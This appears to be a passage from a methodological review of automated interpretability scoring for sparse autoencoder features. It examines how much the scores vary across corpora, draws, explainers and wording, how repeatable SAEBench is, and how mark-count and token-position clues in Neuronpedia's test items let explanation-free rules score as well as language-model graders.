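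SAEs are supposed to produce features with fewer meanings than BERT's neurons, so the BERT results may not fully apply to them. Still, the experiment by van der Ben and colleagues has the same difficulty. They wrote and tested a separate explanation on each corpus, so their results don't show whether an explanation from one corpus works on another. Testing the Pile explanation on Wikipedia would show whether it describes the feature in general or only how the feature behaves on the Pile.

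Average scores changed less than the scores of single features, and not always in the same direction. On Pythia, the average simulation score fell from 0.71 on the Pile to 0.57 on code, while the average detection score rose from 0.66 to 0.69. Van der Ben and colleagues did not find larger changes for corpora that differ more from the SAE's training data, though they had expected to. Paulo and colleagues also found only small changes in median scores when they switched from RedPajama-v2 to the Pile. The median rose from 0.74 to 0.76 for detection and from 0.67 to 0.69 for embedding scores, but these medians don't show how much the scores of single features changed.

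Some features could not be scored on every corpus. Of the 258 Pythia features with at least one activating text in the Pile sample, only 190 had one in all four corpora. Requiring ten activating texts would have removed about half of the features on Apertus. Many features had fewer than ten, which makes their scores even noisier.

### Changing the explainer or the wording

The two explainers had almost the same average scores. On Pythia, explanations by Gemini Flash averaged 0.64 in detection and 0.74 in simulation, and those by GPT-4o mini averaged 0.64 and 0.75. Gemini Flash was also the grader, but it did not score its own explanations higher in these averages. On Apertus, GPT-4o mini's explanations scored slightly higher than Gemini Flash's on all four metrics.

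In Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, explanations written by people scored about as well as those by Llama 70b in fuzzing and detection. Showing the explainer 40 example texts instead of 10 raised the median scores slightly, by 0.03 or 0.04, and showing it 60 brought no further gain.

The wording experiment is the cleanest of the five because the meaning and the texts were supposed to stay the same. Its high ICCs for simulation and detection suggest that the grader responds mostly to an explanation's meaning. Van der Ben and colleagues note as a weakness that Gemini Flash both wrote and graded the paraphrases. It might produce rewordings that it tends to score alike.

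They repeated the experiment on a small scale with GPT-4o mini as the paraphraser. The ICC fell slightly for simulation, from 0.86 to 0.80, and more for purity, from 0.65 to 0.46. It rose for detection, from 0.82 to 0.87, and for fuzzing, from 0.24 to 0.33. They also report that Gemini's paraphrases gave more stable top-ten lists on every metric. But the lifts they print for Gemini match those for Apertus, while the ones for GPT-4o mini fit the Pythia features. On Pythia alone, the lifts correspond to these numbers of shared features:

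| Paraphraser | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 7 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Gemini's lists are more stable on three metrics and less stable in fuzzing. Rewording changed the lists far less than a new draw did, except in fuzzing.

The poor fuzzing results probably reflect this pipeline more than the metric. The average fuzzing score was between 0.53 and 0.57 on Pythia and between 0.51 and 0.53 on Apertus. In the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, the median was 0.76, and 0.51 when the grader was given random explanations. In the wording experiment, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.1 across features, close to the 0.11 that pure guessing on 20 items would produce, and scores that are mostly guesses can't agree across wordings.

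Gemini Flash models can do better at this task. Chen lists stored fuzzing scores for 50 features on Neuronpedia. They average 0.86 with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the grader, 0.84 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.79 with Llama 70b. The features and scoring code differed from those van der Ben and colleagues used, and the unequal number of marks on Neuronpedia's texts may have made the test easier. But the gap between the two sets of scores is large enough to suggest that something in their setup prevented fuzzing from working properly.

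### Is the pipeline more important than the SAE?

The broadest claim of van der Ben and colleagues is that pipeline choices account for more of the variance in scores than the SAE architecture does. They estimated how much each source contributes:

| Source | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38% / 39% | 60% / 46% | 48% / 29% | 24% / 23% |
| Draw | 50% / 47% | 20% / 17% | 11% / 8% | 63% / 62% |
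| Explainer | 5% / 5% | 11% / 9% | 11% / 6% | 7% / 9% |
| Wording | 4% / 5% | 8% / 13% | 29% / 57% | 7% / 5% |
| Architecture | 2% / 3% | 1% / 15% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% |

The first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

The claim compares the sum of four pipeline components with a single architecture component, which favours the pipeline. The result doesn't depend on this summing, though, because the largest pipeline component alone exceeds the architecture component in every column.

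How the paper calculates the shares is a more serious problem. Its equation has terms for the feature, corpus, draw, explainer and architecture, but none for leftover noise or for wording, which gets up to 57% in the results. The results also give no share for the feature. Since the five shares they do give add up to about 100%, they must divide up only the variance from those five sources, not all the variance in the scores.

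The comparison also seems to treat architecture differently from corpus and draw. The same feature gets a score on every corpus and in every draw, so every change in its score can count as pipeline variance, including changes due to chance. Different SAEs have different features, with no one-to-one match between them, so only a shift in the average score can count as an effect of architecture.

The published averages allow a fairer comparison. This table shows the standard deviation of the average scores across the versions of each source, for Pythia:

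| Source | Simulation: share | Simulation: spread of averages | Detection: share | Detection: spread of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38% | 0.060 | 60% | 0.014 |
| Draw | 50% | 0.239 | 20% | 0.007 |
| Explainer | 5% | 0.009 | 11% | 0.004 |
| Wording | 4% | 0.017 | 8% | 0.005 |
| Architecture | 2% | 0.077 | 1% | 0.012 |

These spreads are rough because each source has only two to five versions. Even so, the average simulation score varied more between architectures than between corpora, although the published shares are 2% for architecture and 38% for corpus. In detection, the architectures differed almost as much as the corpora and more than the draws. The largest effect by far is still the shift between draws in simulation, which may be due to a fault in the runs.

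So the published shares are relevant to why a single feature's score changes, but they don't show that the architecture has little effect on a dictionary's average score.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the architectures' averages and found small and inconsistent differences. The Matryoshka SAE had the lowest simulation average on Pythia (0.60) but the highest on Apertus (0.68). However, the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.70 in detection on Apertus, while the other two averaged 0.62. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, that gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which most researchers would consider fairly large.

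Even this gap may not be due to the architecture. The explainer experiment apparently used the same BatchTopK SAE, corpus, explainer and grader, but its average detection score was also 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.15. Two runs of one SAE thus differed as much as two architectures did, possibly because the runs included different proportions of features with fewer than ten activating texts.

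### What one draw is worth

Van der Ben and colleagues used one grader and one layer per model, and they don't claim that their results hold for other graders, layers or SAEs. They call their variance estimates approximate because they didn't test all combinations of corpus, draw, explainer and architecture.

Within that setup, the low reliability of detection scores across draws is the finding that holds up best against these objections. A ranking of individual features from one draw was weak evidence of how the same features would rank in the next. The small number of items and the coarse scores may explain this, but whatever the cause, such a ranking was a poor basis for picking features.

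Averaging over several draws would help. If the errors in different draws are independent and one draw has a reliability of $R$, the average of $k$ draws has a reliability of

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

Detection on Pythia had an ICC of 0.18, so averaging all five draws would raise the reliability to 0.52, and reaching 0.75 would take 14 draws. On Apertus, where the ICC was 0.07, reaching 0.75 would take about 40. Using more texts per draw, or a prompt that lets the grader recognise more than a few of the activating texts, might achieve the same reliability with less computation.

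## Can these scores show which dictionary is better?

One draw does not reliably show which features are best explained, but benchmarks compare whole dictionaries by averaging scores over many features, which removes much of the noise in single scores. The average could still mislead if the dictionaries' averages are very close, or if another pipeline would rank them differently.

### SAEBench's interpretability test

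Chanin calls SAEBench the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs. Its interpretability test picks 1,000 features at random, leaving out those that never fire. GPT-4o mini writes and then grades an explanation for each one.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. For each feature, the program takes windows of 21 tokens from the corpus: 12 around the strongest activations, 7 around activations sampled in proportion to their strength, and 10 at random positions. The explainer receives 15 of the activating windows, with the active tokens marked. The grader receives the other 4 and the 10 random ones, shuffled and unmarked, and lists those in which it predicts the feature will fire.

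The score is accuracy, the share of the 14 verdicts that are right. Usually ten of the windows are inactive, so a grader that always answered "none" would score 10/14, or 0.71. A typical average of 0.84 is less than halfway from 0.71 to a perfect score.

Plain accuracy also gives missed activations and false alarms the same weight. A score of 0.84 means about 2.25 wrong verdicts per feature. If these are all missed activations, the grader recognises fewer than half of the activating windows, and its balanced accuracy is 0.72. If they are all false alarms, it recognises every activating window, and its balanced accuracy is 0.89.

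### How closely the average repeats

Chanin ran SAEBench's metrics five times on one SAE for Gemma 2 2b, with a new random seed each time. The interpretability score had a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. All of this spread is noise, because the SAE was the same each time. Chanin multiplies the standard deviation by 3.93 to get the minimum reliable difference between two single runs, which here is about 0.016. A smaller gap could easily be chance.

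Chanin repeated the exercise on three other SAEs, and also ran a version that scored the same 1,000 features every time:

| SAE | New features each run | Same features each run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2b, 65,000 features | 0.839 ± 0.004 | 0.846 ± 0.002 |
| Gemma 2 2b, 16,000 features | 0.820 ± 0.003 | 0.829 ± 0.003 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 features | 0.868 ± 0.003 | 0.867 ± 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,000 features | 0.860 ± 0.004 | 0.858 ± 0.003 |

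The choice of features and the explainer and grader models both add little noise, but these results don't show which adds more. On the first SAE, fixing the features halved the standard deviation, which would mean that the choice of features caused about three quarters of the variance and the models caused the rest. But on the other SAEs the standard deviation fell by 0.001 or not at all, and with five runs the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. A new seed probably also changes the random windows, so the noise that remains with fixed features may not all come from the models.

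Using a fixed set of features doesn't remove the sampling error from a comparison of two dictionaries, since each dictionary needs its own sample. On the Gemma SAE with 16,000 features, the fixed set averaged 0.829 and the fresh sets averaged 0.820. Always using the fixed set would give very repeatable scores that were probably a little too high.

Averaging several runs per SAE lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs each, Chanin's formula is

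$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of a single run and $t$ comes from Student's distribution. This gives about 2.3$s$ for three runs and 1.5$s$ for five, or 0.009 and 0.006 for the interpretability score. The paper states 1.6$s$ and 1.0$s$, which don't follow from the formula and would let too many chance differences through. Repeating the test is cheap. Chanin spent about $30 on OpenAI's models for at least 20 runs, or at most $1.50 per run.

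Some differences between dictionaries clearly exceed the threshold. The larger Gemma SAE in the table scores 0.019 higher than the smaller one, and each score is an average of five runs. This fits the results of Karvonen and colleagues, who found that interpretability scores generally rose across architectures as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features.

### Different designs and close variants

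Low noise in the scores helps only if the differences between dictionaries are larger than that noise. To test this, Chanin trained two groups of SAEs on Gemma 2 2b and scored them repeatedly during training.

The first group contained four clearly different SAEs, one for each combination of design (BatchTopK or Matryoshka) and average number of active features per token (50 or 100). For each metric, Chanin calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the typical jitter from one checkpoint to the next, after removing the overall training trend.

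The second group contained close variants of one Matryoshka design, which differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step sampled (one to four). Chanin trained each variant three times from different random seeds, and could then estimate how much of a metric's variance came from the variant, how much from the seed, and how much from changes between checkpoints.

The table compares the interpretability score with some other metrics. Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to recognise a concept, such as a profession, from one or a few features. The sae-probes version uses 113 datasets instead of 5. RAVEL's disentanglement score measures whether editing features can change one fact about an entity without changing others.

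| Metric | Minimum reliable difference | Signal-to-noise ratio, different SAEs | Share of variance due to the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | – | 14.2 | 39% |
| sae-probes, five features | 0.008 | about 6 | 25% |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.035 | 4.2 | 5% |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.004 | 2.6 | 25% |
| Interpretability | 0.016 | 1.8 | 16% |

The interpretability score is steadier than sparse probing with one feature, but it separates the four different SAEs less well because their average scores are closer together. If it varies about as much between checkpoints as between runs, two of these SAEs typically differ by only about 0.01, less than the minimum reliable difference.

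Chanin writes that for metrics with a ratio of 2 or less, picking a winner from one checkpoint is "roughly a coin flip". That is too pessimistic for a ratio of 1.8. If the SAEs' true averages follow a normal distribution, the chance that one checkpoint puts a random pair in the right order is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan(1.8)}{\pi} \approx 0.84$$

Picking the best of four SAEs is harder. Each had only one training run, so some of the differences between them may be due to luck in training. Others may be due to sparsity rather than design, since Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with fewer active features often get higher interpretability scores.

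The close variants were harder to separate. Chanin simulated scores that were pure noise and found that the variant's share of the variance exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000 simulations. Only 7 of the 34 scores passed that mark: four basic measures such as reconstruction error, two settings of sae-probes, and RAVEL disentanglement. (Many of the 34 are one metric at different settings.)

The interpretability score fell short at 16%, but it was still somewhat informative. Pure noise would exceed 10% only about 2% of the time. The same variant also ranked best under two of the three training seeds, and the rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.67. Random rankings of four variants would correlate that strongly only about 5% of the time.

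Changes between checkpoints made up 72% of the variance in the interpretability score. Some of this variance came from real improvement during training, so the score might separate finished SAEs somewhat better than the 16% suggests.

Chanin also compared how the metrics ranked the SAEs. Among metrics with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 1, the average rank correlation was 0.44 for the different SAEs but only 0.08 for the close variants. For the close variants, even the rankings from sparse probing with one feature and with ten were negatively correlated (−0.4).

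Karvonen and colleagues chose the metrics to measure different things, so low agreement isn't necessarily a fault. The figure of 0.08 comes from four SAEs and one training seed, so noise must explain part of it. But a researcher who tries a small change to an SAE can't assume that a gain on one metric will show up on the others.

### No test against ground truth

For some metrics, Chanin could check whether better SAEs get better scores. The test used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so Chanin could calculate how well each of 35 SAEs had recovered them. Sparse probing scores tracked recovery well, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Another SAEBench metric, spurious correlation removal, measures whether deleting features can remove a classifier's reliance on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. With 500 features deleted, better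 SAEs tended to get worse scores on this metric, with a correlation of −0.64.

The interpretability score couldn't be tested this way because it requires real text, which the artificial activations lack. The audit therefore doesn't show whether a dictionary with a higher interpretability score has recovered more of a model's true features. Chanin still lists the score among the metrics to report by default, because it gives similar results when repeated and rises steadily during training.

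Two deliberately damaged SAEs give some indirect evidence. Chanin first shuffled the directions that an SAE uses to rebuild activations, which makes its output useless. The interpretability score stayed at 0.790, because it depends only on when features fire. For the second SAE, Chanin replaced the trained weights with random ones and set a threshold that kept the number of active features about the same. Its score was 0.694, slightly below what a grader would get by always answering "none". The test can therefore distinguish this trained SAE from a random one, but it can't detect a dictionary whose features fire at the right times but rebuild activations wrongly.

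### A steady average holds for one pipeline

The average can be this steady even though individual feature scores are unstable, because their independent errors cancel out. But repeating one pipeline can't show how different pipeline choices would affect the average.

The damaged SAEs provide an accidental example. To save computation, Chanin scored them and the original SAE with a reduced setup, which for this metric meant 200 features instead of 1,000. The original SAE scored 0.790 in this setup and 0.820 in the normal one, a difference nearly twice the minimum reliable difference. Using fewer features adds noise but shouldn't lower the average, and chance would typically have moved the mean of these three runs by only about 0.006, so something else probably changed as well.

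A change that lowered every dictionary equally would leave their order intact, but some changes don't. In this invented example, the grader recognises 50% of the activating texts for dictionary A and rejects 98% of the others. For dictionary B, it recognises 80% and rejects 82%. Plain accuracy then depends on the mix of texts:

| Activating and non-activating texts | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
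|---|---|---|
| 4 and 10, as in SAEBench | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 100 and 100, as in Paulo and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 50 and 20, as in EleutherAI | 0.64 | 0.81 |

A scores higher with SAEBench's mix, by a margin that would pass Chanin's threshold, but B scores clearly higher with the other two mixes. All three results would repeat across runs, even though the grader behaves the same way with every mix.

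*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* provides evidence on changing the pipeline, although it compares groups of features within a dictionary rather than whole dictionaries. It introduces a test called DAME, in which the grader reads an explanation and ranks three texts by how strongly the feature fires on them. The score is the share of trials in which the grader gets the whole order right, and guessing would give 17%. The paper then compares the most dominant quarter of features, those that contribute the largest share of total activation, with the rest.

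On six SAEs, the dominant features scored lower on average with every combination of two explainers and two graders, but the size of the gap varied widely:

| Explainer | Grader | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B | −11.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mistral 7B | −3.3 |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-5.6 Sol | −4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | −18.8 |

On two SAEs, the gap was −11.8 and −9.5 points with DAME but almost disappeared with a yes-or-no test on the same features (+0.1 and +0.4 points). These SAEs were chosen because DAME had shown a gap on them, which probably exaggerates the contrast. Even so, confirming a finding with a different grader may not be enough, because the finding may also depend on the metric.

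### One name for many scores

Papers on SAEs often report an "automated interpretability" score, but the name covers several different measurements, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* surveys. *Towards Monosemanticity* used simulation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) had Claude 3 rate how relevant each explanation was. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced written explanations with word patterns that a program can match.

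| Work | Score | Value without any information |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | Correlation of predicted and true activations | 0 |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Rating of high, some or no relevance | Not fixed |
| *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* | Precision and recall, separately | Not fixed |
| Paulo and colleagues, detection | Balanced accuracy or AUC | 0.5 |
| SAEBench | Plain accuracy on 14 windows | 0.71 |
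| *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* | Share of exact rankings of three texts | 0.17 |

The differences in the last column alone rule out many comparisons between papers. An SAE that scores 0.82 on SAEBench is about 38% of the way from an uninformative score to a perfect one, while an SAE that scores 0.74 in Paulo and colleagues' detection test is 48% of the way, so the higher score doesn't show that the first SAE is better explained. Rescaling the scores this way doesn't make them comparable either, because the texts, explainers and graders also differ.

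Papers also differ in which features they average. Most sample features uniformly, so a feature that hardly contributes to the model's activations counts as much as a dominant one. DAME scores equal numbers of features from each quarter of the dominance ranking, and its results show how much the weighting can matter. These are the percentages of exact rankings for two SAE designs:

| Design | Most dominant quarter | Second | Third | Least dominant quarter | Average |
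|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 59.2 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 64.6 | 63.1 |
| Gated | 60.8 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 60.6 | 59.5 |

TopK scores higher on average, but Gated scores higher on the features that contribute most, so giving those features enough weight would put Gated first overall. Neither ranking shows which design is better, because the SAEs come from several models and the Gated ones had far more active features per token.

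Even descriptions of the same benchmark differ. According to the survey *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, SAEBench picks features by their relevance to certain classification tasks and reports a median. Chanin, who ran the code, describes a uniform random choice and reports means. The SAEBench paper by Karvonen and colleagues lists only "1,000 non-dead latents". Chanin's account is probably right, since those runs came within 0.012 of the public SAEBench results on nearly every metric. If so, a test rebuilt from the survey's description would measure something different from SAEBench.

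Scores computed with the same code can still differ in how noisy they are. Wang and colleagues followed SAEBench's procedure for 90 SAEs and scored 1,000 features for each, but they averaged only 100 of them because they also wanted to test those features in steering. With a tenth of the features, the noise should be about √10 times as large, which would raise the smallest reliable difference from 0.016 to about 0.05. They also call the score "average precision", the name of a different metric, but their formula computes plain accuracy.

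Comparisons are most reliable within one study, when every dictionary goes through the same pipeline at a similar sparsity and the gap is larger than the noise. Even then, a higher score shows only that a dictionary's features are better explained. Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores are also better for steering, which means amplifying a feature to change what a model writes. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.30, so the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Noise in the average over 100 features may have weakened the correlation. But when Wang and colleagues selected the features with the largest effect on the model's next-token predictions, the correlation fell to about zero.

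## Could graders agree and still be wrong?

Graders can agree because they understand an explanation in the same way, or because a flaw in the test affects them all alike. Repeating the test doesn't reveal such a flaw. Chanin points out that an arbitrary function of a dictionary's features would pass tests of repeatability and discrimination "while still measuring the wrong thing".

A shared flaw can even make a score look more reliable. Suppose that the features' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the noise in one score has a standard deviation of 0.089, as with 20 texts. The ICC is then 0.24, and the scores correlate with true quality at 0.49. Now add a flaw that raises some features' scores and lowers others', in the same way in every run and regardless of quality, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The ICC counts this as a lasting difference between features:

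$$\frac{0.05^2 + 0.10^2}{0.05^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.089^2} \approx 0.61$$

The scores are now much more repeatable, but their correlation with true quality has fallen to 0.35. If the flaw instead raised every score by the same amount, the ICC wouldn't change.

### Marks that give the answer away

Chen looked for flaws of this kind in the way pipelines build their items. Van der Ben and colleagues couldn't have found them by varying the corpus, draw, explainer and wording, because a clue present in every version adds nothing to the variance. Chen's method uses explanation-free rules, which answer an item from how the pipeline built it, for example from the positions of the marked tokens, without using the explanation or the words of the text. If such a rule scores as well as a grader on the same items, the grader's score alone is no evidence that the explanation is good.

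The clearest case is fuzzing on Neuronpedia. A typical stored run for a feature of GPT-2 small has 20 activating texts and five non-activating ones. The five non-activating texts all have the same number of marked tokens, usually more than the activating texts have. In one run for feature 24047, every non-activating text had two marks and every activating text had one, so a grader could get all 25 answers right just by counting marks.

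Chen's count rule outputs "no" if a text has exactly as many marks as the code gives to non-activating texts, and "yes" otherwise. Over 1,001 runs on 500 random features, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, while the language models that graded the same runs averaged 0.838.

The count rule has an unfair advantage, because it needs to know the number of marks on the non-activating texts in advance. Chen therefore also tried rules that don't need it. One answers yes if a text has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the run. Another answers yes if the marks in a text form one unbroken span. After finding that both did well, Chen fixed them and tested them on 500 new features, with the analysis plan registered beforehand:

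| Rule or grader | First 500 features | 500 new features | 27 Gemma 2 2b runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored language-model graders | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Count rule, given the number | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Fewer marks than the run's maximum | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| Marks form one span | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |

The second and third rules still beat the graders on GPT-2 small. The span rule is the fairest comparison because it uses only the item in question, whereas the maximum rule uses all 25 texts and a grader gets five at a time. On Gemma, the evidence for rules that don't use the number is weak. The span rule scored below the graders, and the maximum rule's lead could easily be due to chance, since the 27 runs cover only 12 features.

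A rule also has to use the clue in the right direction. Chen tried a rule that labeled a text non-activating if it had the most common number of marks in its run. The rule scored 0.173 on GPT-2 small, because most texts in a run are activating.

Neuronpedia stores the graders' answers but not the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks. The reconstruction seems sound, because when Chen ran the site's scoring code on 2,030 stored runs, it reproduced the order of the items in every one. That order depends on the random seed and on the number of marks in the non-activating texts. The check doesn't cover the rule for marking activating texts, because that rule involves no chance. The exact version of the code the site used is also unknown.

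In the same stored runs, two models graded identical items. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70b averaged 0.812. But when Chen reran Llama on the same items and explanations with different hardware and software, it averaged 0.861. That is a change of 0.049, nearly as much as the original 0.052 gap between the two models.

### Clues from position and order

Neuronpedia cuts the activating texts for GPT-2 small to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the feature peaks on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. This hardly matters in detection, where the grader doesn't have to say where the feature fires. In simulation, the grader has to predict the activation on each token, so knowing the position of the peak gives it most of the answer.

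Suppose that, in 25 texts of 17 tokens each, a feature fires only on the middle token of 20 texts, always with the same strength. A rule that predicts 1 on every middle token and 0 elsewhere is wrong about five of the 425 tokens, and its Pearson correlation with the true activations is 0.89. Real features also fire on neighbouring tokens and with varying strength, and Chen measured an average correlation of 0.732 for this rule over the 500 features. Graders with an explanation scored lower. On 49 features, Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, scored 0.478 and Llama 3.1 8b scored 0.386, while the middle-token rule scored about 0.72.

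The middle token is a clue in fuzzing too. It is almost always marked in activating texts and almost never in the others, so answering yes whenever it is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Part of this accuracy is an accident of the code, which resets its random seed before placing the marks and so puts them in the same positions each time. With random positions, the rule would score 0.880, which is still above the graders' average, but it would beat them in only about half of the runs.

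Longer, uncentred texts remove this clue. In the Gemma runs, which use 127-token windows where the peak can be anywhere, the middle-token rule scored 0.003 in simulation and 0.552 in fuzzing. EleutherAI's current code no longer centres its windows by default, but it still leaves a different clue. It always marks one particular position in the non-activating texts, while only 4.3% of activating texts have a mark there. On items that Chen built by following this code, a rule that uses only this position scored 0.978.

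The released files of OpenAI's 2023 simulation data list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first, followed by random ones, so the order is a clue to the activations. Chen predicted 1 for every token in the first five texts and 0 for every other token. Across 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations. GPT-4's predictions, made with OpenAI's explanations, averaged 0.160.

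GPT-4 never saw the file order, so it couldn't have used it. The comparison instead shows how much of a simulation score a grader can earn by telling active texts from inactive ones, without knowing which tokens matter. The correlation splits into two parts:

$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the texts' averages. $B$ is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between texts, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. A grader that gives every token in a text the same value can score at most $\sqrt{B}$, which averaged 0.288 for these neurons.

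This part of the score may be deserved, since a correct explanation that a neuron responds to legal documents should help a grader find the texts that activate it. But this part can also change what a comparison between graders means. On the 400 neurons, Jev averaged 0.197, or 0.037 more than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from differences between texts and 0.010 from differences between tokens within a text. When Chen used rank correlations instead, the lead disappeared.

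### The most that marks can reveal

Chen also gives a limit on what any rule can score if it uses nothing except the marks. Let $p_+(m)$ be the share of activating texts with the pattern of marks $m$, and $p_-(m)$ the share of non-activating texts with that pattern. The distance between the two distributions is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_m \left|p_+(m) - p_-(m)\right|$$

and the rule's balanced accuracy is at most

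$$\frac{1}{2}(1 + D)$$

Suppose that 70% of the activating texts have one mark, 20% have two and 10% have four, while every non-activating text has four. For a rule that only counts marks, $D$ is ½(0.7 + 0.2 + 0.9) = 0.9, and the limit is 0.95. A rule that answers no to texts with four marks and yes to the rest reaches this limit, because it gets 90% of the activating texts and all of the non-activating texts right.

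If both kinds of text have the same distribution of marks, $D$ is zero and no such rule can score above 0.5. On Neuronpedia, the count rule's average of 0.969 implies that $D$ was at least 0.94 on average, so the marks separated the two kinds of text almost completely.

### Did the graders use the clues?

A clue can exist without graders relying on it. The stored graders scored well below the count rule, so they can't have followed it consistently. Chen looked for weaker reliance in activating texts whose marks pointed to the wrong answer. A grader that uses the clue should reject these texts more often than other activating texts from the same run.

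There was no such effect for the number of marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted the misleading texts 5 percentage points more often than the others, and Llama 3.1 70b accepted them 0.5 points less often, which is well within chance.

The middle token gave a different result. Gemini accepted activating texts 24 points less often when the middle token had no mark. In Llama's stored runs the difference was 4 points and could be due to chance, but in Chen's rerun it was 9 points and statistically significant. The comparison is between different texts, so the ones with an unmarked middle token may be harder to judge. But difficulty alone would explain the stored results only if it affected Gemini much more than Llama.

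Chen ran a better test that kept the text and changed only the marks. Each non-activating text got the marks of an activating text of the same length, and two models graded both versions. The count rule fell to 0.499 and the middle-token rule to 0.494, which shows that the change removed the clue. Llama's average changed by −0.001 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.003), so its score of 0.86 didn't depend on the difference in marks.

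The second model, Gemma 3 27b, scored 0.028 higher with the matched marks, because it rejected more of the non-activating texts. A grader that relied on the marks should have done worse without them. But a quarter of Gemma's replies had an unusable format, so this result covers only 386 of the 500 features.

Matching the marks doesn't rule out every shortcut. Each prompt contains five texts, and on average four of them activate the feature. If a feature fires on a single word, that word is marked in most of the texts, so a grader could pick out the text with a different marked word without using the explanation. An explanation-free rule in Chen's sense can't do this, because it doesn't use the words. Paulo and colleagues' grader scored close to chance with random explanations, which is some evidence that graders don't do it either, although their texts and marks differed from Neuronpedia's.

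### Do the clues change comparisons?

The clues are stronger for some dictionaries than for others, so they could change the ranking of dictionaries rather than raise every score equally. On items that Chen built for five dictionaries, the count rule's accuracy ranged from 0.925 to 0.969. This 0.044 gap is larger than some published differences in fuzzing scores, so a grader that followed the marks could score the wrong dictionary higher.

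Chen could check one published difference. Paulo and colleagues had reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for a Gemma 2 9b dictionary with about 131,000 features and 0.73 for one with about 16,000. The count rule scores 0.028 higher on the smaller dictionary, so following the marks would have reduced the published gap rather than created it. Matching the marks changed the gap in Llama's scores by only 0.004, with an interval from −0.007 to 0.015.

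In Chen's runs, Llama scored the smaller dictionary higher, by 0.025 with the original marks and 0.021 with matched ones. Both differences could be chance. The experiment shows that the marks had little effect on this comparison, but it is weaker evidence about the published ranking than it may seem, because it didn't reproduce the published comparison.

Chen also tested whether the centred windows change the ranking of individual features. Jev simulated 49 features on Neuronpedia's stored texts and on new texts without the position clue. Chen decided in advance to call the clue harmful if Jev's scores on the stored texts correlated more strongly with the middle-token rule's scores than with Jev's scores on the new texts. The rank correlations were 0.51 with the rule and 0.73 with the new texts, so the test did not show harm.

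But the test may have been too weak to detect it. On invented rankings, the test reported harm only when the position clue made up at least 60% of the score. Chen then planted a clue in real texts by inserting the middle token a second time, which raised Jev's scores by 0.063 on average. The test never reported harm in 200 trials, but the clue hardly changed the order of the features, so how well the test would detect a real reordering is unknown.

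Jev's average was also higher on the stored texts (0.478) than on the new ones (0.331). A further experiment suggests that this difference comes from length rather than centring. Chen cut the same activations into windows of 17 or 64 tokens, either centred or not. The shorter windows raised the score by 0.084, while centring lowered it by 0.006.

A model trained on such data can still learn the clues. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens fire in the stored texts. On new features, it scored 0.526 when it had the explanations during training and testing, and 0.438 when it never had any. The version without explanations therefore reached 83% of the other's score using only the texts and positions. On texts without the position clue, the version with explanations fell to 0.193.

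### Shuffled explanations

The most direct way to test whether a grader uses an explanation is to swap it for another feature's explanation and see whether the score falls. For this test, Chen built "natural windows". Each of the 49 features usually had five activating texts of 64 tokens, with the peak at a random position, and five random texts. Predicting the middle token scored only 0.003 on these windows.

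| Test | Grader | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, natural windows, 49 features | Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Simulation, natural windows, 49 features | Llama 3.1 8b | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Simulation, OpenAI's data, 400 neurons | Jev | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| Detection, Neuronpedia's texts, 50 features | Jev | 0.803 | 0.504 |

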